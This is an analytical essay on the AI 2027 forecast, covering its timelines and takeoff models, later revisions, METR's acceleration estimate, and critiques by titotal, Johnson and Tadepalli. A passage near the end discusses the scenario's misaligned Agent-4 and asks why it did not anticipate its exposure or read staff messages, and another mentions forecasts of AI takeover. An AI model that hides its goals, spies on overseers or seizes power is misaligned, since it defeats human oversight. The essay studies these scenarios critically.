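In December 2025 the group replaced its old timelines model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference arose because the authors had become less confident that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could do all the coding itself.

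Lifland's personal median moved less than the model's forecast because he had never fully trusted the old model. Its forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and his was 2030, to allow for unforeseen errors. His revised median was early 2032 for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone. Kokotajlo's revised median for an automated coder was late 2029. His earlier figure of 2028 was for the intelligence explosion, which should come later, so his forecast moved by more than the difference between the two dates.

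The best evidence that the authors revise honestly is that eight months after publishing AI 2027, a famous document with the year in its title, they released a model that predicted later dates. Some of the pressure to do so came from outside, since the benchmark misses of 2025 were public and insisting on the original schedule would also have damaged their credibility. But they could have kept quiet or blamed the benchmarks. They also gave the new model adjustable parameters, so that anyone could see which assumptions produced the later dates.

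Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They based the change mostly on measurements. METR had issued a new version of its time-horizon data, which showed a faster trend, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

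Kokotajlo revised his forecast partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had previously thought that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, and he lowered this to one year. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. His median had moved by roughly a year and a half, so lowering the requirement accounts for about a third of the change, though this arithmetic is rough because his model doesn't assume steady doubling. The lower requirement may well have been right, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a new data point.

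In August the group added two more ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive. One extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors preferred, extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a software engineer. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

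- log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings
- 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months, which gives May 2028

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested about 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo used the slower figure partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A campaigner choosing inputs for effect would have used the faster one. The full model, in which the doubling time shortens as automation spreads, still gave him an overall median close to November 2027.

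Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, with a one in ten chance of a date after October 2070. The authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. They said they had tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model.

They also clarified in August that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this, while others had not thought much about it. The clarification makes the forecasts clearer but harder to refute, because a missed date no longer counts against the forecasts if governments or companies deliberately slow development.

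### The November 2026 update

The dates moved much further on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Twelve weeks earlier, Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030. They said the biggest single influence was a report that METR had published on 5 November.

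METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. That score grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, in which case part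 of the apparent acceleration is not real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Outsiders can't check most of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

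To turn METR's estimate into a forecast, the AI Futures Project had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR guessed perhaps 80% and called this substantially uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. A simple calculation gives about the same result. The measured pace is 1.9 times the historical rate, and 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which makes the speed-up due to AI about 1.7. If the true pace were 1.3 times the historical rate, the same calculation would give 1.24, and if it were 3 times, 2.6. The 80% figure is also the hardest part to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the report's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace were redacted.

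The group then compared 1.7 with the scenario and concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it. AI 2027's multiplier is higher, at 1.9 by the end of 2026, but it leaves out growth in computing power, which METR's measure of overall progress includes. AI can speed up algorithmic progress without adding chips, so algorithmic progress has to accelerate by more than the total. Cotra estimated that doubling the overall pace would require algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. By the same proportions, 1.7 overall means about 2.1 to 2.4 for algorithms. That is ahead of the scenario, whose multiplier rises to 3 in January 2027, but by a month or two rather than five. The size of the lead depends on the conversion method, so "five months" is a rough figure.

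This lead is also on only one measure, the speed-up from AI, which until recently was the scenario's worst. A post on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own earlier grading put the speed-up at 17% of the predicted level. The reversal may partly reflect a real acceleration, but it also comes partly from a switch in how the speed-up is measured, from surveys and trials of how much AI helps people to an estimate worked backwards from benchmark scores at one company. METR's report contains no evidence about the scenario's predictions of Chinese centralisation or a dominant American company.

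Next came the date of the superhuman AI researcher, which the group estimated in several ways:

- Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report gave mid-2028.
- Extending an Anthropic graph of how far its research tasks are automated gave late 2027.
- Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index gave July or December 2027.

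The group also used its main model, which simulates many possible futures, and discarded every future in which AI was not making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Across the remaining futures, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later.

These methods agree fairly well, but they rely on the same evidence, mostly from inside Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of them will give dates that are too early. The group had already seen that agreement between methods can mislead. In August, it was encouraged when its three methods for the automated coder gave similar dates. Yet even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance at the time of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

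That figure is evidence against the group's forecasting skill and for its sincerity. If METR is right, a model the group had just described as better grounded missed the most important development of the year by a wide margin, and the error made the group's warning milder. The December 2025 model had produced later dates largely because the authors expected less acceleration before coding was fully automated, and METR reported just such an acceleration.

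A forecaster should also be suspicious of a result with a prior probability under 4%. Filtering the simulations assumes METR's figure is correct and keeps only the few simulated futures that fit it, which are bound to be unusual. The authors looked for faults in their model, but they called that analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They published within five days because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that there might be modelling errors.

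They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. All these figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the same post calls for a pause.

### Tadepalli's objections

The most detailed objection came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's report. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were moving their dates too quickly.

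He began with the gap between AI research and other work. METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, but people with long timelines usually doubt a later step, that an AI which excels at AI research will soon excel at all other work too. Such an AI might need data from other fields that research alone can't supply. METR's report contains no evidence on this, so it gives those people no reason to change their minds. This objection seems right, and it weakens the TED-AI forecast much more than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues did give separate odds for the two, but 35–65% before 2028 still leaves little time between them.

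His next point was about computing power. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain much of the acceleration, but it did not rule out computing power used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of experimental computing power raises overall progress to 1.24 times its usual rate with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has probably done something like this, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If so, AI deserves less than 80% of the credit. This distinction matters for how long the acceleration lasts, even if AI was the original cause because it made the extra chips worth buying, since a company can't keep doubling its chips as easily as it can copy software.

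He then questioned whether AI could be helping researchers as much as the figures require. Cotra had calculated that for overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. New algorithms depend about equally on labour and experiments, so labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settled on about 10 times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of 12 times.

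Claims of this kind of speed-up are strong. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold speed-up is worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise overall progress by only 10–12%.

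This is his strongest argument against the 1.7, but his alternative figure is probably too low. OpenAI's question compared its latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave. METR (2026) had estimated a higher figure in July from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, one standard economic formula gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Applying Cotra's steps in reverse to 2.8 gives an overall pace of about 1.3 to 1.5 times normal. That is a large effect, but it is below 1.7, and Tadepalli's extra chips could explain some of the difference.

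He also pointed to Google DeepMind, which he and many other observers had written off. Its newest Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks. He argued that if progress now depended mostly on better internal AI, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He conceded that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind those of its competitors.

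Lifland and colleagues had anticipated one of these doubts, noting that self-reported speed-ups might be too high. But the method that relies on those reports also gave their latest date, mid-2028, so discounting the reports would push that date even later.

### What other forecasters think

Several other people shortened their timelines in the same week, as Mowshowitz (2026) described in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project was therefore not alone in its reading of METR's report, though these people read one another and share many assumptions.

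Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also thought much of the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives him some support, because the evaluators found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The AI Futures Project published its milder forecast a month after that, without access to the private data.

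## Whether the published models support the story

AI 2027 was published with two quantitative models to support its dates. The timelines model estimates when a company will build a superhuman coder, and the takeoff model estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. Readers who see simulations and confidence intervals will probably assume that the models produced the dates. If they did, the story depends on the models being sound. But if the authors already had the dates, the models may have been a useful check or may mainly have made a guess look scientific.

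### How the timelines model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to forecast when a company will have a superhuman coder. The definition is demanding. 5% of the company's computing budget must be enough to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The first method extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. The forecaster then chooses how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must become. Lifland and Jurkovic both put the doubling time at about 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and a recent one of 3.5. Lifland set the target horizon at ten years of human work, while Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The method adds about four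 months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortens the wait because AI will already be speeding up AI research.

Most of the inputs are ranges. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon, for instance, runs from one month to 1,200 years. A simulation picks a value from each range, works out a date, and repeats this many times. Lifland's median date was August 2027.

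The second method, benchmarks and gaps, is the one Lifland trusted more. It begins with the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then lists what such an AI would still lack and estimates how many months of progress each gap needs, at the pace of 2024. FutureSearch's forecasters made their own estimates. These are the medians:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
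|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost, higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum (months) | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Median date for a superhuman coder | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

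The sums are only a guide, because the simulation draws from ranges and allows for AI speeding up the work. But they show that the same method gave dates up to five years apart because different people put different guesses into it. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives an even later median for FutureSearch, November 2033, after allowing for influences outside the model.

Lifland's figure for working without feedback shows how rough some of the inputs were. He guessed three ranges, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to multiply them, got 0.8 to 45 months, and wrote that "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that". Nobody had the data for a firm answer, and he did at least publish his method.

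### Why shrinking doublings reach any target

The time-horizon method depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be superexponential, meaning that the doublings themselves would speed up even before counting AI's help with research. In those simulations each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Even an endless series of such doublings takes only a limited time:

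4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The table compares this with steady doubling every 4.5 months, leaving out all the model's other adjustments.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months needed, shrinking | Months needed, steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | About 6 working weeks | 29.3 | 45 |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 39.5 | 90 |
| 30 | About 134,000 working years | 43.1 | 135 |

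The curve passes every finite horizon by December 2028, 45 months after the start, so the choice of target matters much less than it seems to. Jurkovic's target takes about ten doublings and Lifland's about sixteen. Lifland's would take 28 months longer to reach if every doubling took the same time, but it takes less than eight months longer because each doubling is shorter than the last.

Peter Johnson, writing on Reddit as Mambo-12345, noticed that the starting point hardly matters either. He objected that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years on this curve. He reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady pace, but it delays Lifland's target by only about eight months in the example above. In Johnson's run of the full simulation, which also includes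 the slower curves, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

In a blog post on reactions to *AI 2027*, the authors conceded that they had implemented the accelerating trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should make clearer how much it influenced their conclusions. They denied that the trend could be applied to a sloth. They argued that the data would show no acceleration at that level, and that their theoretical reason for expecting acceleration, that skills learned on long tasks carry over to longer ones, would not hold. They added that the benchmarks-and-gaps method was much less affected and had informed their views more.

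They are right that a formula can be useful over a limited range and absurd outside it. But Johnson's test also reveals a problem within the range. The measured ability of AI in 2025 is the firmest number in the method, and in the accelerating simulations it has little influence on the date. The 10% has a great deal. Changing only that figure in the simple example gives these dates for Lifland's ten-year target:

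- 5% less time per doubling: June 2029
- 10% less: April 2028
- 15% less: July 2027

The April 2025 model used a fixed 10% in every accelerating simulation. Lifland told Filan on the podcast AXRP that they had picked the number because it "seems roughly reasonable". He had better reasons for expecting some acceleration. Going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, and an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit to its horizon. These are sensible arguments that the trend will bend upwards eventually, but a forecast of 2027 also requires knowing when it will start to bend and how sharply, which they don't show.

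### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a much longer critique of the timelines model. Lifland checked it for factual errors beforehand, and the authors later paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Titotal and the authors never agreed on whether the model had been worth publishing.

One of titotal's criticisms concerned the reasoning behind the accelerating curve. AI 2027 had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this supported acceleration. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay instead undermines the case for acceleration, because new models appear closer together than they were built, which makes progress look faster than it is. Lifland withdrew the argument but kept the curve, although he agreed that its exact form was fairly arbitrary. His updated model gave the 10% figure a range.

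A second curve illustrated the arbitrariness. It fitted METR's 11 data points as well as a fitted version of the authors' formula did, but it gave a time horizon of a few months of work for 2030, while the authors' formula gave infinity. Lifland answered that the alternative seemed less plausible to him. He may be right, but that choice rested on his judgement because the data fitted both curves equally well. With the help from AI included, the model's own central curves fitted METR's past measurements worse than either of these fitted curves.

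The critique also objected to calling the simulations with steady doubling "exponential". These simulations accelerate too, because the model adds AI's growing contribution to research in every case. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have made this clear.

That contribution had problems of its own. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that AI research in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped it up by 3–30%. Lifland replied that he had not had time to study this part of the critique and that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in the same formula. They had meant to make only AI's contribution grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole rate of progress. If AI multiplies progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the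 superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier halfway should be:

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.87

The code gave 3.06. They estimate that this made the model's median about nine months too early. The bug would also explain titotal's odd result for 2022, because in the intended version AI's contribution shrinks towards zero further back in time and leaves the human rate of progress unchanged.

The argument over RE-Bench was more even. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used it and ran instead on ranges they had entered themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges, and titotal withdrew a charge that the write-up had hidden them, since they were in one of its tables. The forecasters had also assumed a ceiling for the scores, and titotal objected that a curve fitted without that assumption would level off at about 0.5, which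 would mean AI never matched the best humans. The forecasters had good reason to reject that lower limit, because known solutions already scored 1.0. They did agree that the RE-Bench stage, left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons, might be unnecessary.

### The graph

The mistake most likely to have misled the public was in a graph on the AI 2027 website, in a box explaining why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. The graph showed time horizons rising steeply, on a curve that no version of the model had produced. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph showed the newest AI's time horizon as 30 minutes, when the correct figure was 15. It also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose scores would have made the fit look worse. The authors explained that those horizons were too short to be meaningful,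 but they had kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds.

Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted it against simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, and agreed that the curve did not represent them. The authors apologised. By then Alexander had presented a version of the graph as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted that a new model's score was consistent with it, while warning that it was too early to tell. Comparing new scores with the graph could therefore test only the drawn curve, not the model.

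This looks more like carelessness than deceit, because Lifland ran the check that confirmed the error. But a group whose stated goal is accurate prediction should have been more careful with the picture people were sharing.

### What was left of the forecast

Lifland had begun correcting the model before titotal's article came out. His May 2025 update, which he credited to Johnson's suggestions, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method's median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest correction accounted for diminishing returns. In the original model, software improved twice as fast if AI made researchers twice as productive. But as the easy improvements run out, each further one takes more work. Correcting this added 13 months to the first method and 8 to the second.

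Both this error and the later bug made AI's help with research look too powerful and made the dates too early. The authors probably did not make these errors on purpose. But people look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them, and a result of 2027 or 2028 would not have surprised this group.

The corrected models still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland also calculated that someone who rejected the built-in acceleration but accepted his other assumptions would still get more than 10%. So the corrections weakened the claim that 2027 was near the middle of the range, but the more modest claim that it was a serious possibility still held. The forum version of the longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, argued that the problems "do not add up to the model being 'bad.'" That depends on what the model was for.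 It showed that a few contestable assumptions lead to a superhuman coder by 2027, but it gave readers who did not already share those assumptions little reason to adopt them.

### The takeoff model

Critics paid less attention to the takeoff model, although Lifland considers it more important. It divides the route to superintelligence into four milestones, in order: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher (far better than any human at choosing and interpreting experiments), and superintelligence in general.

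For each step, the authors estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. Lifland gave AXRP an example with numbers he only roughly remembered. If people would need three years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and the coder makes research five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. The model also assumes that the company gets no new chips during the takeoff, which tends to make the takeoff slower.

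The authors based the speed-ups partly on surveys. They asked, for instance, how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and how much research would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. They had less evidence for the human-only times. Lifland called these the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the figures, and Lifland extrapolated others from Kokotajlo's ideas.

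AI 2027 estimates that the whole route would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it. Steve Newman, who had reviewed a draft, objected that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole job can go, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If just 1% of the hundred years' work stayed at human speed, that 1% alone would take a year. He thought at least one such bottleneck was likely.

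Ryan Greenblatt replied, in a comment the authors endorsed, that this overlooks the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. Such an AI can do everything a human researcher does, so no human-speed tasks would be left. That answers Newman's objection for the later steps, provided such an AI exists, but it doesn't make experiments run faster. Greenblatt agreed that computing power could be a very important bottleneck. He was still hopeful because a typical employee probably gets about a tenth as much out of it as the best one. An AI whose lead over the best employee was twice the best employee's lead over the typical one might therefore get a hundred times as much out of it as the best employee. This argument takes a pattern seen among people and extends it far beyond the human range, where no one had evidence that it holds.

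The one-year takeoff is therefore based on even less data than the date of the superhuman coder. But the full simulations were less dramatic than the story. In at least a tenth of them, superintelligence arrived after 2100, and a substantial share had no intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

### Two defences

Alexander and another defender of AI 2027 described the purpose of these models very differently. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander regretted that many readers had missed the supplements, because he thought the supplements turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

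The other account came from Oliver Habryka, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong of titotal's critique. According to AI Futures Project, he and two colleagues from Lightcone Infrastructure designed and built the AI 2027 website. He was not one of the authors and said he was not speaking for them. He doubted that the curve-fitting in the timelines supplement had caused the beliefs of almost anyone involved. He compared it to a quick calculation in a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy, and wondered whether AI 2027 would have been better without the supplements.

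Kokotajlo then went over the history with Lifland and replied that Habryka was partly right but understated the role of the supplements, since those on computing power and AI goals had informed the story. The year 2027 came instead from Kokotajlo's own median when the group started, which was based on arguments about training AI for long tasks and on what he called a very crude version of the later benchmarks-and-gaps method. The finished timelines model was mostly a check. He wrote that the group would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

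The models did change some minds, so they did not exist only for show. Kokotajlo moved his median a year later, partly because of the timelines work. Lifland told AXRP that his median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 after he worked on the simple forecast.

But if Habryka is broadly right about the timelines, the date never depended on the details of the model. The errors that Johnson and titotal found therefore don't refute the date, but the model can't give it much support either. Defenders can't cite the supplement as the research behind 2027 and then respond to its faults by saying that nobody's belief came from there. In that case, the main evidence for 2027 is the judgement of Kokotajlo and his colleagues, which a reader should weigh by their arguments and record.

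A check also has to be able to fail. This one could have in principle, but the people who chose its inputs already held the belief being checked, and many other inputs would have been defensible. With FutureSearch's inputs, the same model gave 2032. The authors put little effort into it, by their own estimate about 5% of what they put into the scenario. They sent the timelines write-up to people who reviewed later drafts of the story, but they think almost none of them looked at it. The long list of reviewers on the website is therefore very little evidence for the model.

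### Guesswork and what readers are owed

Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told a *New York Times* columnist, in a piece reprinted by The Star, that he was all for forecasts but that this one did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence", or in how AI was developing. The first criticism is too sweeping, because the model does use evidence, including METR's measurements, the RE-Bench scores and the falling price of AI. But that evidence stops well short of 2027, and the rest of the model relies on judgement. His second criticism looks weaker now that the 2025 predictions have been scored, since most predicted faster progress than occurred but few got the direction wrong.

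Taylor G. Lunt, who had published his own predictions for 2027, accepted that AI 2027 contained enough disclaimers. But he objected that its appearance contradicted them, because so many pages of statistics and footnotes made guesses look like serious academic work. Lifland agreed that the takeoff forecast was based on guesswork and that both forecasts should have had a stronger warning in their summaries. He said he might have made a mistake for which he had criticised other forecasters. He rejected only the word "arbitrary", because he thought the group's experience gave its guesses some weight.

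He had already told another LessWrong user that he was reluctant to add such a warning because he feared people outside the forum's community might conclude that the forecast was useless, when he considered it quite informative. He added that this might be motivated reasoning. The admission is uncomfortable for a group that says its only goal is accuracy, because he was deciding whether to state a true and important caveat partly by how it would affect readers' beliefs, as an advocate would. In his favour, he volunteered the admission, and since December 2025 the summary of Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast has included the warning "This forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty."

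A forecast can rely on judgement and still be legitimate. Intelligence analysts and professional forecasters routinely use judgement, and there are no past superintelligences to study. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the practice by arguing that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and compares AI 2027 to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting its course. Writing assumptions down as numbers also lets outsiders find mistakes in them, as Johnson and titotal did.

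The danger is that readers will trust the numbers more than the assumptions justify. One reader brought up *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity and that turned out to contain a spreadsheet error. titotal recommended choosing plans that hold up however AI develops, and not basing life decisions on a model like this. Lifland replied that such advice is hard to follow without at least a rough idea of how likely each future is. *The practical value of flawed models*, by another reader of the critique, makes a similar argument. It praises the technical analysis but finds titotal far too confident about the philosophical conclusions. Lifland has the better argument here, since no plan works equally well in every future. But his model could provide only a rough idea, and readers can treat it as rough only if the authors make the model's limits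 clear.

The authors made some of them clear from the start. They published their inputs with reasons for each, released the code, and put FutureSearch's much later dates beside their own at the top of the timelines forecast. They also explained in a footnote on the front page of AI 2027, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that the scenario showed "something like our mode" and that their medians were somewhat later.

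They were slower to disclose how much the answer depended on a few inputs. Lifland added an analysis of the accelerating curve in his May 2025 update, after Johnson ran his own test. Readers also learned late that the date came before the finished model. Kokotajlo explained this in a forum thread, where few people who had seen the graphs would find it.

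## What a detailed story does to judgement

Many people read only the story in AI 2027, with its Chinese spies, whistleblower and 6–4 vote, and not the supplements. Most of what they believe about 2027 probably comes from that story. It might help them think about a future they had never pictured, but it might also convince them that this future is likely without giving them much reason to think so.

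### What concreteness is good for

Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew that a detailed scenario had drawbacks. In *AI 2027* they call their task impossible and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war that starts in 2027, though they think superhuman AI would depart even further from past cases. They tried anyway because they found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague". The claim that AI could destabilise the world, for example, can hardly be wrong, but it is little use to anyone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, a 1983 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman that Marcus cites against the scenario, makes a similar point about economic forecasts. A prediction of 6–9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3–12%, even though the wider range is more likely to prove correct.

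The authors' main argument for writing a detailed story is that it makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. For example, a reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 does so little in the slowdown ending after researchers catch it. An AI that capable should have predicted its exposure or read the staff's messages about it, yet it lets the committee lock its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it before publication but left the story alone because he could imagine ways for it to make sense. For instance, Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at company politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of the decision. He added that Wei Dai's point could count against the plausibility of the slowdown ending. If the authors had written only that people might catch a misaligned AI in time, Wei Dai would have had no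 specific events to question.

Detail also lets critics point out specific mistakes. Max Harms, another early reader, objected that the scenario had one dominant American company where he expected several close competitors. The *AI 2027* team replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months. When the team later graded the scenario, it put the best American company at most two months ahead, which suggests that Harms was closer to right.

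Arithmetic can settle some disagreements. The technology writer Azeem Azhar worried that tariffs would raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. The AI 2027 team answered that the computation behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year, so the delay would probably be a few months at most. At that rate, computation grows by 17% in about six weeks. Azhar could still be right that tariffs matter for another reason, such as causing a recession, but that would need a separate argument.

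AI 2027 also compares itself to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. The comparison fits AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises better than it fits the published story. The group says every game is different. In some, governments pay little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AGI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, and Taiwan is sometimes invaded. Someone who plays several games sees a range of outcomes, while a reader of AI 2027 sees one course of events that forks near the end.

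### Testing a policy by writing it out

The group later turned its argument for concreteness into a test for policy proposals. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government has already done what best serves its interests. A plan that fails this test has a serious problem, though one that passes may still be bad.

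One of the worked examples is the goal of beating China to AGI. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. The winner could hack Chinese AI projects, license the technology to China, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Having to write what happens after the race shows that "win the race" is an incomplete strategy. Another example is retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Retraining has helped in earlier technological changes, but a scenario writer has to say which jobs the workers move to and how long those jobs last if AI can learn them too.

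The most persuasive example of a detailed story exposing a flaw in its writers' thinking comes from the AI 2027 team's work on its next scenario. While drafting it, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. They say this also changed their real-world policy priorities. This is their own account, but it describes a specific gap that an abstract case for a treaty could easily have hidden.

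Their treatment of AI liability, which would make developers pay for harm their systems cause, is less convincing. They place a liability law in the autumn of 2027 of their own scenario, when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and find that the law makes little difference. That result depends on the scenario they chose. Someone who mainly fears terrorists misusing AI would write a story in which courts still function and the threat of damages makes companies careful. The authors concede this, and say that arguing over which story is more plausible is part of the benefit. But if the choice of scenario can determine which policies fail, scenario scrutiny is only as good as people's judgement of how likely the scenario is. Psychologists have found that the scenario itself easily distorts that judgement.

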